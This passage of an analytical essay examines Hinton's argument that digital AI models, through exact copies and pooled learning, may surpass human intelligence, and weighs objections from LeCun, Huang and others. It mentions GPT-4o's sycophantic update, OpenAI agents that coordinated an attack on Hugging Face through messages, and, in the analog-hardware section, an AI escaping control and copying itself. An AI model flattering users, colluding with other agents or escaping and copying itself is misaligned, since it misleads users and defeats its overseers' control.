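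Distant copies can also share experience without averaging. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a May 2025 model with 32 billion weights, learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying problems and strengthening whatever led to good answers. Machines around the world ran copies of the model and sent their answers to a central trainer, which calculated the new weights and sent them back. The answers were ordinary text, so they took up far less space than gradients would have. Hinton's argument can therefore rest on exact copying alone, and averaging is necessary only when the copies send more than one trainer can process.

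### The objection that released models do not learn

In March 2026, the South Korean news site OhmyNews published an essay by a physicist who thinks Hinton's description of digital copies seriously misleads the public. The essay quotes Hinton as saying that the copies can "share what they know instantly", as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. The weights of a released chatbot are normally fixed, so chatbots in different data centres don't learn from their users and immediately pass the lessons on, though a listener would naturally imagine that they do. Most of a chatbot's learning happens before release, and what looks like memory of earlier conversations comes from saved text.

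This criticism of Hinton's wording is fair, and it is correct about how chatbots ordinarily operate, but it is less effective against his argument, which is about training. The copies of Llama exchanged gradients throughout training, so what each copy learned from its share of the text was soon in all the others. When Meta released the model, every user got a copy with the combined result. Sharing is still a large advantage in learning, even though most of the learning happens before release.

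Companies also use conversations with current models to train later ones, subject to their privacy rules and users' settings. The delay may be months, but every copy of the new version then benefits. Even with that delay, learning shared by every copy is a great advantage over human learning, in which each person has to learn separately.

#### Differences between copies

The OhmyNews essay also objects to Hinton's repeated claim that copies do "exactly" the same thing. Rounding, driver versions and the order of operations can slightly change the results of large parallel calculations. The essay argues that keeping tens of thousands of copies perfectly synchronised in real time would be practically impossible.

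Weight sharing does not need such precision. Copies in a training run are supposed to produce different gradients because they read different text, and rounding normally adds only a little noise to those differences. DiLoCo copies take 500 steps on different text and can still average their weights. Computers copy stored weights exactly, but it is an exaggeration to say that the copies then run exactly alike.

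The physicist also asks what would happen if training on one server's data lowered a weight and training on another's raised it. The two copies of the bird detector had this conflict over the weight from A, and averaging gave a compromise that reduced their combined error. A single copy reading both photographs would have faced the same conflict. Averaging works less well if two groups of users want incompatible things, since a compromise may please neither, but that problem comes from training one model for everybody.

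#### The cost of learning from users

According to OhmyNews, answering users already takes so much time and electricity that also learning from them would be infeasible. A physicist raised this with a chatbot, which calculated that a model would have to answer a new question every few tens of microseconds. The chatbot said all the world's computers together might have enough power for live learning, until the physicist pointed out that a single worldwide model would also have far more users.

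A chatbot's prompted answers are weak evidence, and a rough calculation suggests a different conclusion. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Training on every conversation would therefore take perhaps three times as much computation as holding it, which would be expensive but not impossible. A company could also train on a small selection, since a model would learn little from most conversations.

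OhmyNews makes a stronger point when it says that somebody would have to filter out jokes, mistakes and malicious messages, because sharing spreads bad lessons as efficiently as good ones. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT after training that included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later said that the ratings had probably weakened other training signals that had limited flattery.

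#### Continual learning in use

Some systems already learn from their users while in service. In 2018, Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google described using federated averaging to train the model that suggests the next word on the company's Gboard phone keyboard. About 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences in four or five days. The model had only 1.4 million weights, and the phones trained it only when they were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. This resembles the arrangement that OhmyNews calls unrealistic, though on a tiny scale compared with a modern chatbot.

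Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does something similar with larger models. In September 2025 it reported that it was retraining Tab, a model that suggests changes to code, based on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough responses for the next one took about two hours. In March 2026 it described the same approach for Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks, with a new version about every five hours. Cursor collects responses from many users and trains one set of weights centrally, so one programmer's reaction can affect what every other programmer gets later the same day.

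This falls short of full continual learning, in which a system would keep learning from its own experience without separate rounds of training and release. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, told a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that making full use of experience would require continual learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn), "which we don't yet have" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025). Cursor's rapid updates are consistent with his claim, because its models learn only from signals the company chooses to collect, and each version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it.

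Copies with fixed weights can still exchange information as people do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face had pooled their findings through messages and files, not weights.

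## From faster learning to superior intelligence

Identical copies of a digital model can together read far more than any person, but Hinton draws the stronger conclusion that such models will become more intelligent than people. He moves from one claim to the other quickly. In the last sentence of his Cambridge abstract, on the CSER page, he writes that large digital systems probably learn far better than brains do and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". He does not set the argument out as a list, but it needs five premises:

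1. Digital models run in exact copies, and analog ones do not.
2. Exact copies pool what they learn far faster than teachers can teach.
3. Backpropagation gets more out of each connection than the brain's learning does.
4. No shortage of energy, data or chips cancels these gains.
5. Acquiring knowledge this way amounts to greater intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 are well supported in practice, although pooling makes digital models hundreds of thousands of times faster at reading, not the ten billion times implied by counting exchanged bits.

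### Knowledge per connection

In May 2023 Hinton told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that the brain has 100 trillion connections and large language models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He said GPT-4 might therefore have a much better learning algorithm than we do. He repeated the comparison that October on 60 Minutes.

Both counts are rough. Some estimates of the brain's connections are ten times higher, and OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. Many of the brain's connections also do work that a chatbot doesn't have to do, such as keeping a body upright. But the comparison's main weakness is that it leaves out how much text a person and GPT-4 each learn from.

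Suppose that a model with a trillion weights is trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 was, and that "hundreds of times more" knowledge means 500 times more. The person, as before, takes in 660 million words over sixty years.

| | Person | Model | Model relative to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 1/100 |
| Words heard or read | 660 million | 12 trillion | 18,000 |
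| Knowledge | 1 unit | 500 units | 500 |
| Knowledge per connection | | | 50,000 |
| Knowledge per word | | | 1/36 |

The model holds 50,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the person does, but has learned only a thirty-sixth as much from each word. The second figure slightly favors the person, who has also learned by looking at and handling things. A learner that reads 18,000 times as much will have more to store in each connection, whatever algorithm it uses.

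A formula from DeepMind makes the same point with the algorithm held constant. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, all with backpropagation, and worked out how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, depends on its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens it reads, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with a trillion weights trained on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.08, or about 1.81, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 6. A model with 100 trillion weights would have as many connections as the brain. If it were trained on 860 million tokens, about one person's lifetime of words, its loss would be 1.69 + 0.01 + 1.29, or 2.99, and its perplexity about 20. The second model has a hundred times as many connections and also learned by backpropagation,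 but it predicts text much worse.

These figures are only illustrative, because both models are far larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and other researchers later found mistakes in the fit. Still, the number of connections alone cannot show whether a model has a better algorithm or was trained on more text.

Answering questions on Reddit in 2014, Hinton said that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, so people have far more connections than data. That is about 100,000 connections for every second of life. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about a billion bits, or one for every 100,000 connections. His estimate omits skills such as riding a bicycle, but it suggests that brains have little need to store knowledge compactly. They may use their spare connections to learn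 more from each experience.

He also gave the simpler explanation of the knowledge gap in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024 (date from University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). In Noema Magazine, Gardels quotes him as attributing chatbots' greater knowledge to pooled reading. If that explains the gap, the gap is weak evidence for a better algorithm. Hinton in effect uses it to support both premise 2 and premise 3.

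Experiments in which different algorithms learn from the same text provide better evidence. Backpropagation clearly outperformed forward-forward when Wu and colleagues compared them on language models. But nobody can test the brain's algorithm this way, because nobody knows what it is. Huszár's objection that an undiscovered algorithm may still exist also applies.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. In 2024 the best models did well on tests of grammar but scored only a little above chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world.

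Premise 3 is therefore unproven. Backpropagation stores a great deal in few connections, but the brain seems to learn more from each sentence. Hinton's conclusion can hold without the premise if there is plenty of text, because pooling alone lets digital models acquire more knowledge than people. If text runs short, learning a lot from each example becomes more important.

### Energy, chips and data

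In Hinton's view, exact copying requires high energy use. In *Frontiers of AI*, justunsix, who attended his June 2025 talk in Toronto, records the conclusion that digital computation is preferable if energy is available.

At present energy is cheap compared with the hardware that uses it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said on a podcast in September 2026 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and can bring in $40 to $50 billion a year in rent (reported by 董 in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn). Running a gigawatt for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at 8 cents each would cost about $700 million. Huang sells the chips and has reason to make them sound profitable, but even a tenth of the rent he cited would be several times the electricity bill.

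Getting enough power to one place is harder than paying for it. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, ranked Colossus 2 first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A new grid connection can take years. Total electricity use is less of a concern. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres, including those not used for AI, used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3 per cent in 2030.

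Chips are scarce too. Huang expects demand to exceed supply for at least two or three more years, though he benefits if customers believe this. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power and chips would probably be the tightest limits on growth, but would still allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. On that forecast, shortages delay the largest models and make them more expensive without removing the advantage of copying.

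Data is a more awkward limit because it affects pooling directly. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3.1 had already been trained on about a twentieth of that amount. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text up to about four times is nearly as useful as training it on new text, but that the benefit fades after that. Ten thousand copies can get through the available text much sooner than one copy can, but they have no more text to learn from.

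After that, pooling helps only if the copies can find new experience. Hinton has cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a system that got past the limits of human data. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In Go, the rules determine who has won. Developers now use the same approach to train language models on mathematics and programming, where software can check many of the answers. It is much harder to apply to history or business strategy, which have no automatic test of a good answer. Copies could also learn from users or by operating robots, but those interactions happen in real time. Premise 4 is therefore strongest in subjects where computers can check the answers. In other subjects, the supply of data could slow digital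 models down well before the supply of electricity does.

### Knowledge and intelligence

According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton asked the audience at a lecture at Queen's University in Ontario to imagine a thousand students who each take a different course and share their weights as they go. After a few years, every student knows the content of all thousand courses. The example shows how useful pooling would be, but it also shows the gap in premise 5, because these very well-informed students might still be no better than before at solving a problem that none of the courses covered.

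Hinton connects faster learning to superior intelligence by arguing that a network with far fewer connections than facts cannot store each fact separately, so it has to find what different facts have in common. He often tells interviewers that he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, although they differ enormously in speed and energy. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and an atom bomb produces neutrons faster as their number grows. A system that has read about every subject is well placed to find such analogies, and people have made important discoveries by noticing them.

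This is a good reason to think that broad knowledge contributes to intelligence. However, Hinton chose to compare the compost heap with the bomb, and that was arguably the hard part, because explaining a connection that someone has pointed out takes less insight than noticing it among millions of useless ones.

Whether premise 5 is true also depends on what "intelligence" means. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Knowledge helps with most goals, so on their definition a system that learns more will usually be more intelligent. François Chollet instead defined it in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge and experience. By that standard, a model that needs 18,000 times as much reading as a person is not very intelligent, however much it knows.

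Legg and Hutter's definition suits Hinton's argument better than Chollet's does. Hinton is worried about machines that are much better than people at almost everything, and needing a lot of practice to get there would not make such machines less powerful. But Chollet's definition matters for tasks that nobody has practised, which include some of the most important tasks, such as original research.

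### LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, is his best-known opponent on this question. In July 2025, a day after interviewing LeCun, Nicholas Thompson put LeCun's objections to Hinton in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson summarised LeCun as saying that current AI learns mostly from text, cannot plan, and has no world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person predict an action's effects. LeCun had not softened his position by September 2026, when the French business site Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

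LeCun often supports his point about text with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. The child has received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes alone, nearly twice the size of Llama's training text, assuming four bytes per token. The child has learned from this that unsupported objects fall and that a hidden toy still exists, which LeCun thinks no amount of reading can teach properly.

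The calculation complicates the comparison of reading above, because a child who sees this much is not short of data in the ordinary sense. But one second of vision is usually much like the next, so most of those bytes contain nothing new, and they don't cover subjects learned from text, such as tax law. Chatbots know more than people about subjects with a large written literature but less about moving around a kitchen, so each learner knows most about the kind of data it has had most of.

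LeCun has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time will tend to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

probability of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot recover from one. The second assumption is too strong, because models that write out their reasoning before they answer often detect a mistake and go back. The formula also does not predict how small e could become.

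Hinton replied to Thompson that AI is "improving on all those fronts". He said it was getting better at reasoning and world models, and mentioned the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's work on spatial understanding. Thompson then raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Apple researchers had published the previous month. The researchers gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy collapsed and they spent less effort as the puzzles got harder.

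Hinton thought the paper's readers had drawn "entirely the wrong lesson". He compared the models to a young adult who solves easy problems, takes longer over moderate ones and gives up quickly on very hard ones. Most people would say this person was not very good at reasoning, but nobody would say they could not reason at all. Critics of the paper pointed out that a tower of 15 discs takes at least 32,767 moves, so a model asked to write out every one could reach its output limit even if its method was correct.

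Thompson asked whether models that give up on hard problems could solve the extremely hard ones that would make them dangerous. Hinton said it depends on how smart they get, which is true but assumes they will keep improving. His reply to LeCun is a forecast that later results can test.

Hinton's argument also covers more than the language models LeCun objects to. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong design and wants to build systems that learn world models from video and other sensory data. Those systems would also run on digital computers, so engineers could copy them exactly and average what the copies learned. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually. If he is right about language models, that will happen later than Hinton fears, but for much the same reasons.

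### Three measures from 2026

METR, the evaluation organisation, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest METR's tasks can measure reliably.

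If fatal mistakes occur at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, a horizon more than 270 times as long means the mistake rate is less than 1/270 of what it was. Long answers may still be riskier than short ones, but the risk has fallen quickly. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, so the result is less informative about messier work.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is closer to his idea of intelligence. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about half of one per cent. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent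 with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot learn how a new environment works or plan within it. But the same model's two September scores differ by 37 points, so the surrounding software matters a great deal. The environments are also much simpler than a kitchen, and developers can train their models on similar games, in which case the scores would partly reflect practice rather than the ability to learn a new environment.

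Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) obtained a less impressive result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to rule out bad luck, but the outcome fits the suspicion that models can acquire technical knowledge faster than the judgement to use it well.

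Together, the results support Hinton over LeCun on whether language models would keep improving at reasoning and planning. They support premise 5 less strongly, because none of them isolates the effect of pooled knowledge. Between 2023 and 2026, developers also changed their training methods, added reinforcement learning and let models spend longer on each problem.

### Huang's attack on Hinton's predictions

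Jensen Huang objects to Hinton's forecasts more than to his premises. In a New York Times podcast episode released on 23 September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate that AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying society. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he also called such statements irresponsible, cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, and said that "all of his predictions have been wrong".

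Hinton answered in a Guardian interview published on 13 October, which *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. He said he was pointing to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Hinton and Huang agree more than they seem to about Hinton's estimate of the risk. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", as Scribner points out, and he has elsewhere called the figure a gut feeling. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports his argument that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. This is a good reply to Huang, who, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, has put the chance that AI will destroy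 the world by 2030 at zero. It is also a problem for the bus comparison, because a bus company can estimate its risk from past crashes.

Hinton's claim that he predicts nothing specific is less convincing. In the same Guardian interview he said that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the alien beings that people are creating. According to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, he had been saying in June 2026 that these beings would soon be much smarter than us. A year earlier, he had guessed that superintelligence was ten to twenty years away. These statements about timing make his record as a forecaster relevant.

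Critics cite Hinton's prediction about radiology more often than any other. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In the Digital Watch transcript he says he was talking about interpreting medical images and expected radiologists to check the machine's work. He thinks he was wrong by "about a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

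That defence is only partial, since the advice concerned people's careers as well as images, and hospitals that had followed it would be worse off today. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* notes that AI now appears in nearly every part of radiology but there is still a shortage of radiologists, and that Hinton has admitted giving too much weight to image analysis.

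Hinton was roughly right about what neural networks would learn to do, but wrong about how soon and what it would mean for the whole job. Inferring general superiority from one impressive ability, as Premise 5 does, risks a similar mistake. But Huang exaggerates when he says that every prediction was wrong. Hinton insisted for decades that neural networks would work when most of his field disagreed, and Huang's company owes much of its value to Hinton being right.

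Hinton told NDTV that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down because he wants to sell more chips. That is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. Neither Huang's interests nor Hinton's record affects whether the premises about copying and pooling are true, and anyone can test those premises.

### Analog hardware as a safety measure

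In an August 2023 interview with Steven Levy for Wired's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Has a Hopeful Plan*, Hinton concluded that if exact copying and pooling make digital systems superior, machines that lack both should be easier to live with. He suggested that developers should not "make everything digital", because analog machines cannot pool what they learn. He said an analog machine with general intelligence would be much more like a human and could not absorb as much information as a digital one.

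The proposal would have some advantages. Stolen weights from an analog model would work badly, or not at all, on other hardware. A machine that escaped its owner's control could not copy itself onto thousands of other machines, and destroying its hardware would destroy what it had learned. Developers would also have to teach each new machine separately, so they could not quickly produce a million skilled ones.

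But analog hardware would give only incomplete protection. Analog machines could still teach each other by distillation, and they might do it much faster than people can, by exchanging full sets of probabilities instead of sentences. If engineers learned to make analog chips that matched closely enough, the machines could share weights as well. They could also work together without sharing any weights. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through messages, which analog hardware would not have prevented, and Hinton told NDTV that their use of a message board was a stark warning.

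The larger difficulty is that Hinton's own argument gives companies a reason to reject analog hardware. A company that chose it would save energy, which is a small part of its costs, but would give up backpropagation, exact copies and pooled learning, all of which its digital competitors would keep. Governments would therefore have to restrict large digital models before the analog approach could make anyone safer, and a government able to do that could limit the most dangerous digital systems directly.

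## What changed Hinton's mind between 2022 and 2023

In April 2022 Hinton could explain the difference between mortal and immortal computers in detail, and it didn't seem to trouble him. By May 2023 he was telling reporters that digital intelligence might replace people. His talks and interviews in between show roughly when his views changed, and the dates rule out some of the simpler explanations.

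### Mortal computers without alarm

In an episode of Theory and Practice released on 12 April 2022, Hinton said he expected both mortal and digital computers to have a future. He called distillation the best way for a mortal computer to pass on its knowledge, but did not mention that identical digital copies could pool what they learned.

When the hosts asked what AI still lacked, Hinton first named the fast-changing weights that brains have. He thought artificial networks could not use them until engineers built different hardware.

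His only comment on timing was a joke. "I always believe we're gonna get there in about five years," he said. When a host objected that it is always five years away, Hinton, who was 74, replied that this time he only had five years. He soon added that he was wary of predicting anything further ahead than that. The hosts then invited him to speculate freely about the future of AI. Someone who feared extinction would probably have mentioned it then, but Hinton talked about better chips and the need for new ideas. He said his greatest hope had already been fulfilled, because people had finally realised that networks could learn by following gradients.

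Hinton gave his NeurIPS talk on mortal computers on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *At NeurIPS 2022, generative AI and LLMs are hot topics* (2022), he said that such computers would not arrive "for a few years" but that there was every reason to investigate them. He had told VentureBeat in September that the future of computing was analog.

Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which Hinton has a stake, interviewed him just after the talk. When asked what was wrong with backpropagation, he said it depended on energy-intensive digital hardware. He admitted that if you want a billion mortal computers to do something, you have to train each one separately, which he compared to "having a billion toddlers". He gave this as the reason computer scientists disliked the idea. The published excerpt contains nothing about danger.

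Hinton's paper on the forward-forward algorithm, released with the talk, comes closer to his later argument. In it he lists the benefits of keeping software separate from hardware, including that many copies of a model can work through a huge dataset in parallel. This is the basis of weight sharing. In December 2022 he was proposing to give up this benefit to save energy.

Hinton had therefore drawn the main distinction about a year before he said publicly that he was afraid, and had written down the point about parallel copies several months before he said so. The idea alone cannot have been enough to frighten him.

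### The first public signs of worry

In January 2023 Hinton was still promoting his new algorithm, and spent an episode of the podcast Eye on AI explaining it. The first sign of a change comes from an interview with Brook Silva-Braga for CBS, which took place at the Vector Institute in Toronto on 1 March, according to Lifeboat Foundation (2023).

Hinton described the two kinds of hardware again, this time including pooling. According to the summary in Art Dog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!*, he said running many identical copies takes about a megawatt, compared with 30 watts for a brain.

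He also said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less", according to a transcript in the LessWrong post *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* (2023). He would not completely rule out five years, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way".

Silva-Braga asked Hinton whether a fast takeoff concerned him, and whether he shared the fear that a much smarter system could be massively dangerous. Hinton answered "a bit" to both. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between nought and 100 per cent, then added that it was "not inconceivable". He said his worry was a political system in which everybody needs to be sensible. Just before the question, he had said that President Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if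 he had them. The post's author concluded that Hinton seemed more worried about people misusing AI than about an accidental catastrophe, which is a fair reading of the passage.

By 1 March, Hinton had the full hardware comparison and a shorter timeline, and he accepted that extinction was possible. But in the roughly two minutes that the post transcribes, he did not connect the danger with the hardware. He may have been holding back, since he still worked for Google and later said that people at big companies censor themselves.

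Later that month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Hinton declined to sign it because China would not stop, he told Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, so his refusal does not show that he was unworried. Scanlan reproduced Rothman's November 2023 profile with annotations for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard.

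### May 2023

*‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) announced Hinton's departure in The New York Times on 1 May. In it, Hinton said that what was going on in AI systems was maybe "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain", a remark that TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech* also quotes. He was more cautious with the BBC, saying that the systems were not more intelligent than people yet, as far as he could tell, but "soon may be" (quoted in IFLScience's *Nightmare scenario godfather of AI quits Google to warn about dangers*).

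His worry had begun well before that week. When Lazarus met him for The Spectator ten minutes after the news broke, Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). If that is accurate, he was already worried by about the time of the CBS interview, and his mild answers there understated it.

On the podcast in 2022, Hinton had described immortality in computers as a convenience for banks. At the MIT Technology Review conference on 3 May 2023, he used the same term to make a much darker point. Brown reports that he said people had worked out how to build immortal beings, and that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us". He now thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

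Hinton set out the whole argument in his Cambridge lecture on 25 May. The abstract, in *Two Paths to Intelligence* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, starts with much the same material as his NeurIPS talk in December, including low-power analog hardware and an algorithm that could train it. The December talk had gone on from there to the idea of a talking toaster. In May, Hinton instead compared analog learning unfavourably with backpropagation and weight sharing, and concluded that digital systems might soon be much more intelligent than people. He ended by saying that the most urgent research question in AI is how to make sure such systems never want to take control.

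### His changing timelines

Hinton gave his old and new estimates several times in 2023, with slightly different figures. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* and the LessWrong transcript word the CBS quotation a little differently but give the same numbers. He gave The New York Times a longer timeline for his earlier estimate, which DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes. On 3 May, he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives the same range.

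| Date | What he was predicting | Earlier estimate, as he recalled it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | "General purpose AI" | "20-50 years" | "20 years or less" |
| 1 May 2023 | AI "smarter than people" | "30 to 50 years or even longer away" | "Obviously, I no longer think that" |
| 3 May 2023 | Digital intelligence overtaking people | None given | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" |
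| June 2025 | Superintelligence | None given | Ten to twenty years, possibly fifty |

Counting from 2023, Hinton's old estimate of 20 to 50 years gives a range of 2043 to 2073. His new estimate of 5 to 20 years gives 2028 to 2043, so the new range ends where the old one begins. Hinton was 75, so he would have been at least 95 when it happened under the old estimate, but he had a reasonable chance of living to see it under the new one.

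The table also shows that Hinton's recollection of his earlier estimate changed between March and May, when its low end rose from 20 years to 30. This may be partly because he was answering different questions, since general-purpose AI could arrive some time before AI that is smarter than people. In 2015 Hinton told Raffi Khatchadourian of The New Yorker that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", which was then 55 years away. That supports the longer estimate and shows that his former scepticism was real.

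His estimates have not kept getting shorter since then. In June 2025 he gave a range of 2035 to 2045, which starts seven years later than the range he gave in May 2023. In 2026 he told The Guardian that people had only a couple of years to adapt, but he was talking about how long society has to prepare, which does not necessarily mean that superintelligence will arrive by then.

### The search for an analog rival to backpropagation

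One explanation for the change is that Hinton tried to find a good learning procedure for analog hardware and failed. In his Romanes Lecture in February 2024, he said that he had spent his last couple of years at Google thinking about analog computation, had never made it work, and had come to appreciate digital computation along the way.

Hinton had little time to see forward-forward fail before he changed his mind, though. In December 2022 he was still hopeful about it. Alice Oh, the lead programme chair of NeurIPS, told VentureBeat that it could be "really novel and significant" but that people would need time to replicate and improve it. TIME dates his change of mind to February 2023, too soon for anyone outside his group to have tested the algorithm thoroughly. The clearest evidence that it does badly in large language models comes from 2026. If failure changed his mind, it must have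 been through his own experience with the algorithm, and he has not described a particular experiment that persuaded him.

Hinton's failure to match backpropagation by copying the brain's way of learning would also have been ambiguous. Backpropagation could be better, or he might not yet have worked out what the brain does. For most of his career he assumed the second. He told Rothman that he found backpropagation "so unsatisfying intellectually", and added that "unfortunately, it just works better". He had known for decades that it worked better on a computer. To conclude that it might also be better than the brain, he needed evidence about what networks trained with it could do.

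The failed search can therefore explain why Hinton stopped expecting analog machines to beat digital ones, but it does not explain his fear, because a researcher whose hardware project has gone badly is usually just disappointed.

### PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Hinton names three language models when he explains the change, and they appeared at very different times.

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022 with examples of the model explaining jokes. Theory and Practice released its episode eight days later, though it may have been recorded earlier. Hinton worked at Google and almost certainly knew about PaLM, yet he gave a cheerful talk about toasters eight months after the announcement. PaLM is therefore a weak explanation for his change of mind for the same reason mortal computation is, because he knew about both long before he was publicly alarmed.

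Hinton had, however, apparently set the joke test before he saw PaLM pass it. An undated University of Toronto article from his years at Google, *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton*, has a headline predicting that AI would eventually surpass the brain but that getting jokes "could take time". That timing makes it more credible that PaLM's result impressed him, though it may have taken him a while to see what followed from it.

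ChatGPT is the explanation that best fits the dates. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within three months Hinton had shortened his timeline. Rothman writes that the more Hinton used it, the more uneasy he got. After someone at Fox News asked him for an interview, Hinton composed the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that he was calling Fox News fake. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it astonished him by adding that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin.

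This was a better test than PaLM's published examples because Hinton had just written the joke, so the model could not have read an explanation of it. But he gave a strong hint by pointing out the space. Rothman also does not date the episode, and Fox News seems more likely to have asked Hinton for an interview about AI after he became famous for his warnings than before. If so, the episode can only have strengthened a worry he already had.

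A further difficulty is that Hinton had seen similar systems inside Google a year before ChatGPT, as he said on The Diary of a CEO in 2025. For him the novelty may have been the public release. TechSpot reports that he had considered Google a good steward of AI because it held back systems that could cause harm, and that he thought the race that followed might be impossible to stop. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched one in Bing the next day, so the race became public in the same month that TIME places his change of mind. Competition could easily have made him more afraid of what companies would do with AI, but it would not have made him think that digital models were better than brains, which is the part of the change he talks about most.

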